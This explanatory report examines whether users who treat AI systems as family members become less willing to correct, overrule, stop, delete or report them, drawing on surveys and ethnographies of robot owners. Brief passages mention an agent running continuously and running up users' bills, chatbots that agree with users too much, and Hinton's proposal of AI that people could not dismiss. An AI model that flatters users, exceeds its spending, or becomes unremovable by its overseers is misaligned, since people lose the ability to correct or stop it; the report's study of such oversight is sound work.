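# Treating AI as family: how it affects users' willingness to correct it, report it or shut it down

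## What does it mean to treat an AI as kin, and what oversight could that affect?

Some people describe a chatbot, robot or other artificial intelligence (AI) system as their child, parent, spouse or sibling. Some companies sell their products in similar language, and at least one famous AI scientist recommends it. These users also help keep the systems in check by noticing mistakes, refusing bad advice, switching the systems off and complaining. The question is whether thinking of an AI as family makes them slower to do so.

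Researchers have rarely tested directly whether treating an AI as family affects users' willingness to correct it, report it or shut it down. Most have studied friendship, romance or emotional attachment in general, and findings about an AI girlfriend may not hold for an AI daughter.

### Kinship as anthropologists use the word

In everyday English, relatives are people connected by birth or marriage. Anthropologists use the word more broadly. In a 2013 book on what kinship is, Marshall Sahlins wrote that kin take part in one another's existence, which he called "mutuality of being". Carsten (2018) starts from that phrase in *The Stuff of Kinship*. Her own earlier term, "relatedness", let her describe a tie without first deciding whether it was biological or social.

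Carsten's main case is the Malaysian island of Langkawi, where a family fostered her during fieldwork in the early 1980s. Villagers told her that rice turns into blood in the body, so people who eat from one hearth come to share blood. They expected foster children who stayed long enough to grow to look like their foster parents, and they remarked with approval that her skin was getting darker. People there made kinship by living and eating together, and it could weaken when they moved away and visits became rare.

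Anthropologists use the term "fictive kin" for people who take on a family role without being related by birth or marriage. Godparents are the best-known example. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fictive Kinship*, such ties are usually voluntary and both parties must consent. In the Latin American form, *compadrazgo*, the bond between the parents and the godparents matters more than the bond with the child.

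A machine can meet some anthropological criteria for kinship but not others. A user can name it, keep it in the house, talk to it every evening and feel obliged to it. It cannot share a meal, and its consent, if it can consent at all, is whatever its maker trained it to express. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Clare Huntington, a professor of family law, counts the bond as a relationship because users experience it as one, but denies that it is reciprocal. The anthropology still explains how someone could call an AI "my daughter" without being confused about biology. Some of Sahlins's critics put birth back at the centre of kinship and hold that people extend words like "mother" from the typical case to anyone who resembles it in a few respects. People could extend those words to a machine in the same way.

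### Four terms that need separating

*Kinship framing* means describing or treating a machine as a relative or family pet. It can be just a figure of speech, as when an office calls its newest invoicing program "the baby of the family" but nobody there would miss the program or thinks it resembles a person. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) classify such talk as personification, a way of representing things, and distinguish it from actually attributing human properties to them.

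*Attachment* is an emotional bond that makes a person seek closeness to the machine and feel distress at losing it. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, add two functions from the psychology of human bonds: the attachment figure comforts the person in bad moments (a "safe haven") and gives them confidence to try things (a "secure base"). They note that people also become attached to pets and favourite objects, so attachment does not require a family label. For example, a man might open the same writing assistant whenever he is anxious and be miserable when it goes offline, even though he thinks of it as software and has never given it a name.

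*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits to a machine. The traits need not be mental. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a paper on measuring how readily people explain what robots do in terms of mental states, gives the example of seeing faces in clouds. Seeing a face in the front of a robot vacuum cleaner is similar.

*Mind attribution* is the belief that a machine can think, intend or feel. It is usually a kind of anthropomorphism, but an engineer could believe that a system has intentions utterly unlike a human being's and have no fondness for it. People can also anthropomorphize a system without believing it has a mind. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) recommends treating AI systems as human-like because this predicts their behaviour. He compares it to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which commits nobody to the view that a company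 has thoughts. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* uses "mentalization" for reading mental states into a thing and "humanization" for treating it as if it were human. Kinship framing is closer to humanization.

In real households the four probably tend to occur together, so if a woman will not switch off the robot she calls her son, any of them might be the reason. A study that measured only her attachment would not show whether calling it her son affected her decision.

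### Who starts the framing

Often the user assigns the AI its role, and not always on purpose. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began by asking chatbots to work out the calories in her dogs' food. She ended up in love with a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot, which she calls Theodore. Her attachment is romantic rather than familial, but a man called Lamar, in Marlowe (2026), *Julia is kind, sweet and plans to raise two kids*, plans to adopt children and bring them up with his chatbot partner, which would make the chatbot a parent. Someone other than the user can also assign the role. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, reports on a mother who built an AI copy of herself so that her 15-year-old son could ask it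 for advice while she was away.

Products can also lead users to treat an AI as kin. *Their AI Children Never Had to Go to School*, from the personal blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, points to companion apps that invite users to teach their AI, help it grow and take it up through levels. It opens with a second-hand, unverifiable anecdote about two women who set homework for their "AI children" and felt that a vendor had insulted their parenting when he remarked that the model would already know much of the material. Huntington uses the term "AI companion" but warns that companies adopted it partly to humanise chatbots.

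Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, proposed in August 2025 that companies give their AI models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said that you can fire an assistant, but "you can’t fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Hinton still wants humans to have some influence. At a Toronto conference covered in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he offered mother and baby as a model of the less intelligent party controlling the more intelligent one. But that control would depend on the machine's concern for people, who would no longer be able to dismiss it.

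Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, takes the opposite view. *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Claude can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner." But Theodore is Claude, which shows that users can give an AI a role its maker has rejected.

### What a user can do to check a machine

*User oversight* covers five acts. Their stakes differ a good deal between a chatbot, which only converses, and an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as buying things or changing files.

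| Act | If the user of a chatbot fails to do it | If the user of an agent fails to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting: pointing out an error and having it fixed | A false answer stands, and the user may pass it on | The error carries over into the next action, such as a wrong order or a damaged file |
| Overruling: deciding against its advice or plan | The user follows poor advice | The purchase or the change goes through |
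| Stopping: pausing it or switching it off | A harmful conversation runs on | Costs mount and the actions continue |
| Deleting: removing it, or its memory and character, for good | The user can always drift back to a harmful companion | The software may keep its access to accounts and files |
| Reporting: telling the provider, an employer or a regulator | Other users meet the same fault | Other people lose money or data, perhaps without learning why |

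The agent column now has a real example in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in China in early 2026. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes people using it to pick stocks, buy lottery tickets and open online shops, and paying for the computation it used. OECD's incident record *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026) lists users who faced unexpectedly high bills because the agent ran continuously. These users also spoke of "raising a lobster", a phrase they coined from the product's logo, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). The phrase falls short of kinship framing, but it shows that people can apply the language of rearing to software that spends their money.

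Stopping an agent is also harder than it sounds. An agent can sell off a portfolio or erase a file system, and Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a stop at one point may leave the activity running somewhere else. The European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but someone must be willing to press it. Perez recalls a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The case did not involve affection for a machine, but it shows that a working control is of little use if nobody uses it. If kinship matters at all here, it would matter by affecting people's willingness to use the control.

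*Model retirement*, a provider's withdrawal of a model from service, does not belong on the list. As *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) observes, a companion's continuity depends on corporate decisions. Users may protest against a retirement out of the same feelings that would stop them deleting a companion themselves, but when they protest they are pressuring a company, not failing to use a power of their own.

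### Four ways kinship could weaken oversight

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, coined the term "empathic shutdown problem" for the worry that people who empathise with an AI system might be unwilling to turn it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. Engineers had long asked a different question, whether the system would let people turn it off. The article compares the unwillingness to that of families who shield a relative who has committed a crime. It proposes hypotheses without testing them, and it covers AI companions treated as friends and romantic partners as well as family. At least four motives could lie behind a refusal to shut a system down, and researchers could in principle tell them apart because they predict different behaviour.

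The simplest explanation for users' reluctance to switch off an AI is a belief that it can be hurt. Reluctance should then rise and fall with that belief, so a user who becomes convinced that the system feels nothing when it is off should be more willing to switch it off. Knox and colleagues suggest that AI companions offer this reassurance. The reluctance should also extend to a stranger's machine, because ownership doesn't affect whether a machine can be hurt.

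The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* defines loyalty roughly as a disposition to stick with a tie one values for its own sake, even at a possible sacrifice to oneself. Its test is conduct rather than strength of feeling, so a questionnaire about closeness cannot establish loyalty. Better evidence would be a user who knows that the machine did wrong and does not think it can suffer, but still makes some personal sacrifice to cover for it. Because loyalty is selective, the same user would report an identical machine belonging to a neighbour. Loyalty can even outlast the judgement that its object deserves it, as when parents say "He will always be our son."

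Philosophers disagree about how much loyalty impairs judgment. Ashley Purdy argues that a loyal person acts at once and resists reconsidering. The encyclopedia treats this as loyalty gone wrong, since people also recognise a loyal opposition, and any loyalty worth calling a virtue is open to corrective criticism. It uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice (trying to change the thing one is loyal to) and exit (leaving it). If this view is right, a loyal user might correct an AI freely and still refuse to delete it.

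A felt duty of care is a separate motive, because a person can think that a machine might suffer without feeling responsible for preventing it. Knox and colleagues reproduce a public post from about 2022 by a user of Replika, a companion chatbot. The user calls the chatbot a friend and knows it is a program, but still feels negligent for having created something whose existence depended on their visits. One post about a friendship is weak evidence about families, but it suggests looking for people who log in out of guilt, pay for a subscription they no longer enjoy, or arrange for someone to take over. Handing the machine to a reliable new keeper should relieve this sense of duty much more than it would weaken loyalty.

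The last motive, fear of losing a shared history, concerns the user's own loss and requires no belief about the machine's mind. Knox and colleagues mention two occasions for it: an upgrade that lacks the old system's memories, and a "rollback", which resets a companion to an earlier state and erases everything since. This fear should affect users' willingness to delete or reset a companion, but hardly affect their willingness to correct a wrong date. Researchers could test this by offering users a complete backup and seeing whether they then delete the companion.

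None of the four requires a family label. Friends are also loyal, for example, and a diary also holds a shared history. People who call an AI their child may also have been more attached to it from the start, so simply comparing them with other users would be misleading. To test whether kinship itself has an effect, a researcher would have to give similar people the same AI for the same length of time, encourage only some of them to treat it as family, and record what they all do when it makes mistakes.

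Such an experiment might well find the opposite, because relatives can be a person's strictest supervisors. *Fictive Kinship* says that fictive ties strengthen social control, among other things, and Anthropology News notes that godparent bonds sometimes reinforce hierarchies. Carsten complains that her colleagues dwell on the warmth of kinship and neglect its coercion and exclusions. Someone who thinks of an agent as a child in their charge may check its work more often than someone who thinks of it as an appliance, though that probably depends on which relative they have in mind. Families also tend to handle problems privately, so the same user might correct the machine more but report it less. A study that added the five acts into a single score could miss both effects.

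## How many people regard an AI as a friend or family member?

In the United States, roughly one adult internet user in twelve considers a chatbot a friend. There seems to be no comparable figure for people who consider one a relative, because pollsters rarely offer that answer. The closest result comes from Japan, where young workers compared AI to a human role and "mother" tied for fourth place.

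All these figures are based on stated attitudes or self-reported habits. They suggest how many people might have a motive to treat a machine leniently, but they don't show whether any of those people do so.

### Friendship with chatbots in the United States and Britain

The most detailed survey is Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), for which the polling firm YouGov questioned American adults online between 18 and 22 May 2026. It classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but defines the term broadly. People qualified if they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in the past six months for any of seven purposes, which ranged from romantic chat to simple amusement. Asking for a funny poem would probably have been enough. Only 20% of AI companion users had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat.

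A thousand companion users then answered the full questionnaire. Asked "Do you consider AI to be a friend?", 31% said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated. Companion users make up 27% of adult internet users, so about 8.4% of all adult internet users consider AI a friend (0.31 × 0.27), assuming that nobody outside the group does. The pollsters asked only companion users, but people who have not used a chatbot even for fun are unlikely to think of one as a friend.

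The pollsters also asked companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. 24% said they would miss it a lot, which is about 6.5% of all adult internet users. Another 40% would miss it a bit, and 36% would not miss it at all.

Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, published its full question wording. The number of people counted as regarding an AI as a friend depends heavily on that wording. The last column below shows each result multiplied by 27%.

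| What companion users said | Share of companion users | Share of all adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| AI has become "somewhat like a friend or confidante" (one of three descriptions on offer) | 17% | 4.6% |
| They consider AI to be a friend | 31% | 8.4% |
| They agree that their interactions with AI are "a kind of friendship" | 42% | 11.3% |
| They have given their chatbot a name | 19% | 5.1% |
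| They would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot | 24% | 6.5% |
| They would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI | 38% | 10.3% |

All three friendship figures come from the same thousand people. The lowest came from a question that also let them answer that AI is just a tool (45% chose this) or that it is mostly a tool but good for the occasional friendly conversation (38%). Evidently, many people who will agree to the word "friendship" prefer "mostly a tool" when it is an option. The highest figure came from an agree-or-disagree statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement.

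The 38% who would feel a personal loss are not necessarily emotionally attached to an AI either. The statement was about AI in general, so someone who relies on it to write invoices could honestly agree. In its summary of the results, Elon University also reports that 47% of companion users regularly use two or more chatbots or personalities. Some may be attached to one persona and use the others for work, but the figure does not suggest that exclusive bonds are the norm.

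Attributing a mind to AI was at least as common as regarding it as a friend. Thirty-six per cent of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and 43% agreed that it understands them as a person. But 35% also said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 about their use of chatbots, not their relationships with them. About half use chatbots, while 10% of all adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, those last two shares are 20% and 7%, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

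Pew's 4% is probably lower than Elon's 27% mostly because Pew didn't count entertainment or general personal advice as companionship. More surprisingly, the share who call AI a friend (8.4%, Elon) is about twice the share who use it for companionship (4%, Pew). The populations and dates differ a little, but some people apparently call a chatbot a friend without thinking that they go to it for company. They may mean little more by "friend" than that it is helpful and pleasant to deal with.

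British figures are higher than Pew's, though the question was again broader. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Far more had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT than products designed for companionship, so a count of companion-app customers would miss most of these people.

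### Mothers, counsellors and lovers in Japan

In the winter of 2025, Mynavi, a Japanese job information company, asked several hundred people aged 18 to 29 which human role they would compare AI to. Nakagawa's news story *Experts warn over growing dependence on conversational AI* reports that working adults most often chose "counselor" (21.6%). "Friend" and "teacher" came next, and "lover" and "mother" tied for fourth. The story doesn't include a percentage for "mother".

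This is weak evidence that people see AI as family. Mynavi asked respondents to compare AI to a person, and apparently only the university students could answer that they didn't. A young worker who thinks of ChatGPT as software would still have had to pick someone, and "mother" is a reasonable choice for something that is always available and gives advice about everything. Among the students who made a comparison, "friend" came first with 18.9%.

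Two other Japanese surveys let people choose their own words, and the answers they highlight include no family words. For *20代の意識・実態調査2025* (2025), a survey of attitudes, the insurer Gibraltar Life asked 4,700 people in their twenties what conversational AI was to them. The top answers were "convenient", someone to ask or consult, someone to kill time with, "useful" and someone to talk to. The advertising company Dentsu asked 350 people from their teens to their sixties a similar question. *Do People Prefer Talking to AI Over Other People!?* (Onoe, 2026) reports that the most common description was "a convenient tool". Others called AI a partner or sidekick, a best friend, a teacher or a boyfriend. A few people in either survey may have written "mother" or "little brother", but not enough for those answers to make the published lists.

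More often, Japanese pollsters ask users to compare AI with family members. In February 2026 the country's Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, surveyed 1,442 users of generative AI aged ten and over. It asked the 1,038 who used chatbots whom they found easiest to consult. *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026) reports that the most common answers were a spouse or partner (36%), friends and mothers (16% each), and conversational AI (11%). The commission recruited equal numbers from each age group, so its sample has more elderly people than a typical group of AI users would. Nakagawa mentions an earlier Dentsu survey in which 64.9% of AI users said they could easily share emotions with conversational AI, and 62.7% said the same of their mothers.

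Such comparisons show that AI does some of the things relatives do, but not that anyone considers it a relative, since people can confide in a barman without thinking of him as family.

Even the most striking Japanese result is a prediction about other people. Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) reports interviews from June 2026 in which 24.9% of adults expected more advanced AI to replace friends and family, while 65.1% did not. For many respondents, this was probably a general worry about technology rather than a result of their own bonds with AI. The belief was almost as common among people in their fifties (31.4%) as among those under 30 (32.5%), although the younger group was about twice as likely to use generative AI.

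### Belief in AI sentience and support for AI rights

Pollsters have also measured the belief that machines can feel, another possible reason for not switching them off. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has tracked this belief in the United States since 2021 through its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The questions cover robots and AI systems in general, so the results don't measure friendship or kinship.

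The latest survey wave with published results dates from November and December 2024, which is a long time ago for this technology. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report that 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults believed sentient AI already existed, 45% did not, and 38% were not sure. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results.

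More people support protecting sentient AI than believe it exists. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), which covers the 2021 and 2023 survey waves, found that 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AI. On an item close to user oversight, 45.2% thought it would be wrong to reprogram a sentient AI without its consent. Reprogramming is somewhat like the "rollback" that companion users fear, but the item concerned a hypothetical machine that really is sentient, so people who agree with it may still be willing to reset the chatbot on their phone.

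Many of the same respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI, with agreement at 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. (AIMS leaves out people with no opinion when it calculates agreement, so the shares of all adults are somewhat lower.) A person could support a ban to avoid creating a being that might suffer, and also think that nobody should tamper with such a being once it exists. Someone else could support the same ban out of fear and switch the machine off without hesitation. The percentages do not separate these two people, who would behave very differently as users.

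Pauketat and colleagues also put the questions from the 2024 wave to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies many academic studies with participants. These people had more experience with AI than the 2024 respondents but expressed less moral concern for it, and only 11% believed that sentient AI existed. Differences in age, politics and exposure to AI did not reliably explain the gap. Experiments on Prolific users may therefore underestimate the wider public's sympathy for machines.

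### Why the answers are hard to interpret

The problem of wording remains even when people describe an AI in their own words. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an academic paper with the same title as the Elon report, only 11.8% of the chatbot users studied chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship freely. Both answers could be true. A person might use a chatbot mainly for work and grow fond of it, or might write "my friend" playfully rather than literally.

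Family words are even more ambiguous than "friend". "It's like a mother to me" can express dependence, irritation at being nagged or, in some cases, perhaps a real sense of kinship. A poll that records only the word will put all of these people in one category.

The written comments that Elon University collected after its friendship question show that whether people call AI a friend matches only loosely how they feel about it. One person said they were not friends with AI because it is not a living being, but admitted feeling bad about trash-talking it. A ChatGPT user who calls it "Bestie" and counts it as a friend also fears what AI will become and thinks it best to stay on its good side. Another person called AI a friendly tool and described an honest relationship in which it tells them their flaws and they correct its mistakes. The last two people are both warm towards their chatbots,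 but only the second mentions correcting one.

Dentsu's main survey of May 2026, with 3,000 respondents, shows a similar mixture on a larger scale. Onoe reports that 43.6% of the people who often consult AI prefer talking to it over talking to people, but 70.6% of the same group say they often think its opinions or judgements are wrong. At least some of them must therefore prefer talking to AI even though they often think it is wrong.

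None of these pollsters report whether people who call an AI a friend, or compare it to a mother, are less willing to delete it, overrule it or complain about it. They could learn more by asking respondents whether they would replace their AI tomorrow if a better one came along. One respondent to the Elon survey, who regards AI as a tool, volunteered that they would switch "with zero emotional response", but answers from the people who chose "mother" would be more informative.

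## What have ethnographers seen when machines are treated as family?

Ethnographers spend time with people, watch how they live and ask what things mean to them. They try to see what people do when a chatbot they call a friend breaks, which pollsters don't see when they count such friendships. Most ethnographers work with small groups that they did not pick at random, and without a comparison group. They can therefore show that a practice exists and how people make sense of it, but not how common it is, and they can only suggest what caused it.

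The people in the studies below went to a lot of trouble for machines they regarded as family or something close to it. They hoarded spare parts, paid for expensive repairs and in one case bought a new refrigerator. But many also switched the machine off, sent it back or gave it up for parts. All of the machines were physical robots, and most could neither hold a conversation nor do much harm. Ethnographers might see something quite different in a family with an AI agent.

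### Funerals for robot dogs

In April 2018 the Buddhist priest Ōi Bungen held a memorial service at a rural Japanese temple for 109 AIBOs, robot dogs that Sony had launched in 1999 and discontinued in 2006. The anthropologist Daniel White was there, along with about fifty other people. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, White and Katsuno (2021) describe the ceremony and their conversations over about a year with Ōi, other priests, engineers and robot enthusiasts.

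AIBO owners dressed their robots and met up to watch them play. Many felt that their robot had a personality or a spirit, and they came to regard it as a member of the family, much like a pet. At the service, Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra and performed a rite to free the robots' spirits from their bodies. The owners were outnumbered by employees of A-FUN, a repair company founded by a former Sony engineer, who then packed the bodies into boxes and took them away for spare parts.

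A-FUN's founder, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, had approached Ōi about the funeral on behalf of owners who found it hard to part with robots that were beyond repair but could still supply parts. The funeral did not save the robots and was not meant to. If anything, it made it easier to take them apart.

In *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, Kamino, Šabanović and Jung (2024) report what they learned from Emiko Norimatsu, who helps run the AIBO repair company A-FUN. The company needs five or six donor robots to refurbish one AIBO, and it uses the word "donation" so that customers don't feel they are throwing the robot away. When Sony stopped supporting the first generation in 2014, a few owners gave up one of their own AIBOs so that A-FUN could repair others. More recently, people have donated AIBOs that belonged to their dead parents, because they would feel guilty about putting the robots out with the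 burnable rubbish.

Other owners keep a robot on display at home long after it has stopped moving. According to Norimatsu, many disappointed owners disposed of their broken AIBOs in the years before A-FUN offered repairs. The robots on Ōi's altar came from neither group, so the service is a poor guide to what AIBO owners generally do.

The bond did change decisions about repair. A-FUN warns customers that repairs can cost up to $700 and may not succeed, but people still ask for them. Some want the scratches left alone because they see them as proof of a life shared with the robot. None of this weakens user oversight, though it probably keeps old machines running longer than their makers intended.

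Kamino and colleagues also interviewed 13 robot owners in greater Tokyo in 2023. They owned the relaunched aibo, LOVOT (a furry robot on wheels) or RoBoHoN (a small humanoid with a child's voice). Several were stocking up on parts. Most worried about what would happen to the robot after they died, and three friends had promised to look after one another's aibos. A RoBoHoN owner did not want to erase her robot's memory during her lifetime because "it represents our accumulated history". These remarks fit two of the motives described earlier, a felt duty of care and the fear of losing a shared history, but they are stated attitudes, and nobody had asked the RoBoHoN owner to erase anything.

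One couple had done what she was unwilling to do. The husband had taken over his late mother's aibo, which had been in the hospital room with her when she died. He looked a lot like her, and he said the robot kept mistaking him for her and came to him every day as if it were searching for her. He and his wife found this so hard to watch that they wiped its memory. They still play with it at the hour his mother used to. The wife worries about who will care for it when she is gone. After saying so, she laughed and said she turns it on and off all the time "at my convenience".

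This is only one household, and the interviewer heard about the reset rather than seeing it. Still, grief was the reason for the reset, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot bring themselves to switch off or reset a machine they love.

A family would face a harder decision with a deadbot, an AI system that imitates a person who has died. Wiping it would erase the imitation of the mother, while the couple erased a pet's record of her. Relatives might also disagree about wiping it, since a son could find comfort in a voice that his sister can't bear to hear. Some Chinese users have already lost personas modelled on dead relatives, but a provider made that decision when it withdrew the AI behind them.

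Attachment could also affect how people behave in an emergency. After the Noto earthquake of January 2024, a LOVOT owner asked on social media whether they could take the robot to a shelter. The maker's chief executive, Kaname Hayashi, replied that a connected robot's memories were backed up and added, "Don't feel guilty about leaving your LOVOT behind." He evidently thought the owner might hesitate to leave the robot, and that knowing about the backup would help. It would be useful to know what owners who received this advice did.

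### Roomba owners who rearranged their homes

The Roomba is a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner with no face or voice. For *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 owners in the United States, Britain, Finland and Austria, 18 by telephone and 12 by email. They recruited owners from a Roomba forum, choosing those whose posts already showed a strong tie to the machine. They did not visit the homes, so the results are what enthusiasts reported about themselves.

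Even in this group, few people described the Roomba as family. When the researchers asked who lived in the household, three people listed the Roomba, with its name and age. Another called hers "my BABY". Most described it as some kind of companion, such as a helpful assistant or something like a pet. Many more people named their Roomba (21 of the 30), and 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or a character of its own. Some of them knew that it didn't. One man, for example, described his two Roombas as having different personalities but added that they ran on the same or similar software.

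The owners put up with a lot. They freed the Roomba when it got stuck under chairs, and often said they felt sorry for it. Many cleaned its brushes after nearly every run. Twenty-seven of the 30 had altered their homes to suit it, usually by lifting wires or moving furniture. One threw away a rug, and another replaced a refrigerator that was too low for the robot to pass under. A woman whose early models kept failing bought new ones instead of giving up on the product.

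This was partly leniency, but these people also watched their machines closely. They often followed them around to see where they went wrong, and one told his off for nearly hitting another robot. They mostly responded to faults by changing the house, since they couldn't reprogram a vacuum cleaner and could change little else. The same people might behave differently with a chatbot, because they could simply tell it that it was wrong.

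It is also unclear whether affection made them do the work. Someone who spends a weekend raising the furniture for a machine may grow fond of it as a result. The forum also attracted people who liked gadgets, and 13 of the 30 households owned other robots. Some of the same behaviour appeared in Jodi Forlizzi's research on Roombas. According to NSF's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, one family named theirs "Robby" and a woman said "Excuse me" when she bumped into hers.

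One household's Roomba, Spot, needed replacing, and the company would send a different unit in exchange. The household had "some real reservation" about this because Spot was more than a robot to them, but they sent Spot back anyway.

### A grandchild from the welfare office

AIBO and Roomba owners mostly chose their own words for the machine, but in South Korea a company and local officials present a doll called Hyodol as a family member. Hyodol is a soft doll that represents a child of about seven, and its name combines "doll" with the Korean word for filial piety. It reminds older people to take their medicine, plays songs and asks for hugs. TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* reports that close to 15,000 are in use. *The Robotic Multi-Care Network* (2024) reports that public welfare institutions have distributed over 90% of the dolls, some at "adoption"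 ceremonies. At one presentation, the company's chief executive told the older people that Hyodol would be "a good son" and told their caregivers to treat it as an assistant.

*The Robotic Multi-Care Network* is based on fieldwork that began in 2020 and included attending the doll programme's training sessions, ceremonies and home installations, and interviewing users, caregivers and company staff. One user, an 84-year-old woman called Eun-Jeong who had suffered from severe depression, answered everything her doll said. When it told her it had had a nightmare, she comforted it. She knew that its mouth was stitched shut and that the voice came from a device inside. She treated it like a grandchild even though she did not believe it was alive and the dolls of that period could not hold a two-way conversation.

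Other users treated the doll as equipment, comparing it with smart speakers and suggesting improvements. One man recorded the message "I want to die today" on his doll and went out. When his caregivers heard the message the next day, they rushed to his home and learned that he was feeding the pigeons. A social worker thought he had used the doll to get the attention of overworked staff.

Some of the strongly attached users were reluctant to send the doll away for about a week when it needed a new battery, cleaning or a software upgrade. This is the clearest example in these studies of a family-like bond getting in the way of maintenance. However, being reluctant doesn't mean they refused, and some may have dreaded a silent week at home more than any harm to the doll.

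The programme also limited users' control over the doll, whatever they felt about it. A company instructor told caregivers to handle older people's complaints by explaining how the doll worked, rather than pass them on to the company, because he attributed most complaints to inexperience. The doll sends information about its user's activity to caregivers through an app, so covering it with clothes can set off an alert. When the funding ends, usually after two years, the institution may take the doll back. If an old woman never complains to the maker about her "grandchild", she may be loyal to it, or she may have complained to a caregiver who didn't pass it on.

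The best record of behaviour comes from a US study, *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024), in which 41 older Korean immigrants received free Hyodol "grandchild" dolls. Six people returned theirs within a week. After four months the remaining 35 could choose whether to keep the doll, and 24 kept it while 11 gave it back. In total, 17 of the 41 (41%) returned the doll.

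Several of the people who returned the doll after four months were fond of it. One said her heart warmed when it called her grandma. Another said it was as if somebody were with her, but she turned it off because it talked over the television. Noise was the group's most common complaint. One woman adored the doll at first, until it kept repeating itself: "Then I realize it's a robot."

Those who kept the doll rated it higher for warmth and competence, at an average of 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.17 among those who returned it. (The abstract says the groups did not differ on this, but the results contradict it.) Affection may not be why they kept it, because the groups also differed in other ways. Nine of the 24 keepers had a diagnosis of depression, and 13 were in touch with their adult children only once every six months or less. Neither was true of any returner. People with little family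 contact may have needed the company more. Lee and colleagues also collected the ratings at the end of the study, when participants may already have decided whether to keep the doll.

In the interviews, users seemed to forgive the doll when it gave wrong information about the weather or the season, and some felt guilty that they did not play with it enough. *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026) found a similar worry among Hyodol users in South Korea. The doll supported them emotionally, but they risked becoming too dependent on it and anxious about "mutual care". *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim) describes a doll whose childlike shape encourages people to hug it, dress it and look after it.

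One would expect such guilt from people who feel a duty of care, but it doesn't always keep them attached to the doll. Being a grandparent to a doll that constantly asks to have its hand held is tiring, and some users called these requests "bothersome".

### Bomb-disposal teams

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams about the remote-controlled robots they sent to inspect and disarm explosives. She did not observe the teams on missions.

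Her interviewees insisted that a robot was a tool, though they also spoke of it as an extension of themselves or a team mascot, and often called it "he" or "she". They did not describe the robots as relatives. Robots that went wrong annoyed them. One soldier said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was "anger and frustration", because it would lose its signal or start spinning in circles. Several had fixed a robot's shortcomings on the spot, for instance by taping a tool to its claw. Some said a robot was only as good as its operator, and joked that you could recognise the operator's attitude in how it moved.

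According to University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, military robot operators reported frustration, anger and even sadness when a robot was destroyed, but said that attachment did not affect their performance. They often named the robots, according to PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013). They still sent the robots towards bombs, and a 26-year-old staff sergeant told Carpenter, "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable."

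One team leader explained that without a robot he would have had to put on the bomb suit and go himself, so it makes sense that the bond would lose out here. These soldiers had also trained themselves to put their feelings aside until the job was over. They sometimes walked into danger to fetch a robot that was stuck or had lost its connection, but the team leader described this as a practical problem with the equipment, not as a rescue.

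Bomb-disposal technicians' accounts of their own performance deserve some caution, because they have good reasons not to admit, to an interviewer or to themselves, that they hesitated over a robot. Carpenter wondered whether attachment might compromise missions, but only a comparison of actual decisions could settle that. The operators also controlled the robots directly, so unlike users of AI agents, they did not have to judge whether the machine had made a bad choice.

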